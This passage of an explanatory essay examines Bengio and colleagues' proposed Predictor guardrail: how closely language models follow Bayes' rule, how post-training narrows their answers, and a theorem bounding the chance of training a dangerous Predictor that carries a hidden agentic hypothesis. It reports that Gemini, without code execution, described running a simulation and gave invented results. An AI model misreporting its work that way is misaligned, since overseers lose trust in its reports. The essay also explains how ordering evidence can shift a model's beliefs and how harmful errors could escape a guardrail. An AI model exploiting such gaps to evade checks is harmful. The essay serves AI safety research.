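The separate chats are the better test for a guardrail whose Predictor keeps no memory between queries. An exact average would pass, because every answer comes from the same posterior. Within one chat, a model can use simple arithmetic to make its later answers fit the earlier ones, without using any stable set of hypotheses.

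Filbry and colleagues then tested learning from evidence in ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds. A model could use up to six experiments to identify which of eight protein classes it was studying. Its prompt gave the prior and the formulas relating each class to the possible results. They ran 40 trials and compared each model with an exact Bayesian calculation that chose its own experiments. When the models had to answer without working through intermediate steps, all five ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than the exact calculation did.

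Reasoning removed most of this gap. In one example with four classes, the correct posterior after a measurement was 96.7 percent for one class and 3.3 percent for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3 and 35.7 percent without reasoning, but exactly the correct percentages when it used reasoning.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the calculation has to simulate many possible cases. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro such a problem under three conditions:

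| Protein class | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | Reasoning and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning only and no way to run code, Gemini correctly identified the need for a simulation, but then described running one and reported invented results. When the prompt forbade simulation, it ruled out two classes that together hold 42 percent of the posterior. Such an error would be serious in a guardrail, because it could discard the hypothesis that predicts harm. Later evidence couldn't restore that hypothesis, since a weight of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the reference.

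ProteinWorld shows that these models can carry out Bayes' rule when the prompt lists the hypotheses, but not that their ordinary answers average over explanations of their training data. An animal guessing game in the same study comes a little closer, because the models had to supply the hypotheses themselves. The researchers compared each model's beliefs with what Bayes' rule implied, given the model's own judgement of how well each animal fitted each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the model was still judging an explicit list of animals, and any hypothesis missing from the list had no weight.

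*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also found partial agreement with Bayes' rule. It gave seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters new evidence over several turns of conversation. The models had to estimate a hidden quantity, make forecasts from it, and allow for the persona of the user who reported the evidence. Larger models did better, but their updates only occasionally matched the exact posterior.

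*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) asked models to judge a legal case over three rounds of evidence. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, but they also depended on the order of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, order can't matter, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and telling the models to use Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect. Somebody who controls the order of the evidence could therefore shift such a model's beliefs without adding any facts.

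*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how well changes in models' beliefs during games correlated with the correct changes. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, but this agreement weakened as the games went on. A model's stated beliefs may therefore understate how well it averages over hypotheses internally, but a guardrail that uses only the stated probability doesn't benefit from the better internal averaging.

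### Narrower answers after post-training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. This *post-training* can make its answers much less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3-14B from before and after post-training, drawing ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping similar ones. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58 after post-training, and the share of questions with all ten answers in one group rose from 1 percent to 28.5 percent.

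Answers were grouped by shared pairs of words, so two answers with the same meaning could count as different. The original model's score of 9.26 therefore doesn't show that it was representing nine explanations. The paper does report that the model's answers were meaningful and not random text.

Post-training may not be the only cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers were already very similar after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and responses. Models without any post-training also gave the same narrow answers to certain prompts. The paper concludes that the pattern is already present in the original model, and that post-training reveals and strengthens it.

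According to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger models give answers with a wider range of meanings before post-training, but post-training may also narrow that range more than it does in smaller models. The paper proposes training the model on what to say and how to say it as separate parts, so that it learns to write better answers while keeping the original range of meanings.

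Uniform answers alone aren't evidence against averaging, because the town's averaging predictor also answers 84 percent every time. The narrowing matters when a system depends on varied draws, as the Explainer does. If its 20 explanations are all paraphrases of one, it has in effect sampled once, and averaging them gives false reassurance.

Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start the Predictor from an existing language model, so it wouldn't inherit this problem. They suggest, however, that experiments that retrain an existing model could provide useful evidence. Such experiments would need to check how many different explanations remain after retraining, as well as how accurate the final probabilities are.

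### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

A Predictor that only approximates the posterior will make errors, and some patterns of errors could let a serious harm through. The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance that training produces a Predictor with such a pattern. For a given harm, Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. They calculate those odds with the exact posterior.

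Training involves chance, because the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. The theorem considers all the Predictors that might result and sorts them into narrow bands according to their *loss*, the training score that measures how far they are from the exact posterior. It then uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random.
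- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad times its initial value, and that initial value is at most R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of the fractions in the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

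The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on the two numbers being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors in a particular pattern, and few Predictors with the same total error have that pattern. They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. Training might still favour them by accident, if they share some feature that it does respond to. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

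Formally, C_bad only has to be finite, which isn't enough. If R_shell were 10^-20,000 and C_bad were 10^20,000, the theorem would allow any probability up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. An agentic hypothesis with a large enough share of the posterior could make this false, and the theorem would then give no protection, because it uses the posterior as its standard of safety. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

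R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, so a single band with a high fraction can make the limit useless. Suppose untrained Predictors give every statement a probability of about one half. A guardrail that blocks any answer with an estimated probability of harm above 5 percent would then block everything. But the guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the estimated harm of releasing an answer with that of withholding it. Those two estimates would be almost equal, so this guardrail would let everything through. If it were screening a chatbot that would otherwise do serious harm, nearly every untrained Predictor would be dangerous and R_shell would be close to 1.

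A sharper version in an appendix to the paper avoids this problem by limiting the danger in each band separately and weighting each band by the chance that the Predictor is in it at that stage of training. Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This result doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor partway through training.

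### One cause for 10,000 errors

The paper uses the mental-health chatbot described earlier to illustrate how small R_shell might be. In this example, 10^-20,000 is the fraction of Predictors in a loss band that misjudge all 10,000 critical replies to the chatbot's 100 users.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gave an earlier version of this argument using Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^-200. But a network trained only to predict experts' moves would find many good ones, even without being rewarded for winning. So winning play, though extremely rare among all possible players, is common among those that predict experts well. The safety argument therefore needs dangerous Predictors to be rare among those with low loss, which is why the theorem uses loss bands.

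The figure of 10^-20,000 also depends on the errors being independent. A 1 percent chance of each error is compatible with very different chances of making them all:

| Separate causes behind the 10,000 errors | Fraction of Predictors that make all of them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^-20,000 |
| 100, one for each user | 10^-200 |
| 10 | 10^-20 |
| 1 | 1% |

In the last row, the same 1 percent of Predictors misjudge every reply. Even a much rarer common cause would contribute far more to the dangerous fraction than the independent errors do. If one Predictor in a million has a fault that makes it misjudge all 10,000 replies, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a million.

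Errors in a neural network are likely to have common causes, because the network uses the same internal machinery to answer many questions. A Predictor that wrongly learned that flattery is harmless would misjudge many of the chatbot's replies for the same reason. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, training a model on one narrow task changed its behaviour in many unrelated conversations.

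If a Predictor settled on an agentic hypothesis, that would be another shared cause of low harm estimates, since one plan could produce all of them. Suppose training left each Predictor following a single hypothesis, chosen with probability proportional to its posterior. If 1 percent of the posterior were agentic, one trained Predictor in 100 would follow an agentic hypothesis, the same rate as when sampling once. The training objective penalises following one hypothesis instead of the average, but the penalty may be small if the agentic hypothesis gives the same answers as the honest ones on almost every question.

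The theorem doesn't need independence, because R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors with the whole harmful pattern, whatever produces it. Bengio and colleagues also count a Predictor as dangerous if it causes such harm by giving a hidden malicious agent more weight than the posterior does. The objection about common causes therefore doesn't affect the theorem, but it means the illustration gives no reason to expect R_shell to be anywhere near 10^-20,000.

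The appendix argues geometrically that errors rarely concentrate on critical questions, without multiplying the probabilities of separate errors. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a billion questions, 10,000 of which are critical, and the arrow points in a random direction. On average, the critical questions account for 0.001 percent of its squared length. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for ten times as much is less than 10^-30,000.

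Real errors may not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along *flat directions* of the loss, which are changes to a Predictor that barely affect its training score. A band can contain many Predictors that differ mainly in these directions, so harmful errors could be common within it.

This could happen through errors on questions that have little weight in training. The paper requires training to give safety questions a minimum total weight, but that weight may be spread over many questions. If a million safety questions share 10 percent of the weight equally, ten critical ones have only a millionth of the total. A Predictor could get all ten badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss. The argument is stronger for harms that require errors on thousands of questions, because those errors are more likely to raise the loss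 noticeably.

Bengio and colleagues propose experiments that could prove them wrong. One is to train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Another is to check whether anything the training process responds to, such as the steepness or curvature of the loss, predicts which Predictors are dangerous.

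Researchers could use the same trained networks to look for common causes of errors. If 1 percent of the networks miss one harm and 1 percent miss another, independence implies that about one in 10,000 will miss both, while a shared cause could raise that to one in 100. Among 3,000 small networks, researchers would probably find none that miss both harms if the errors are independent, and about 30 if a shared cause raises the rate to one in 100.
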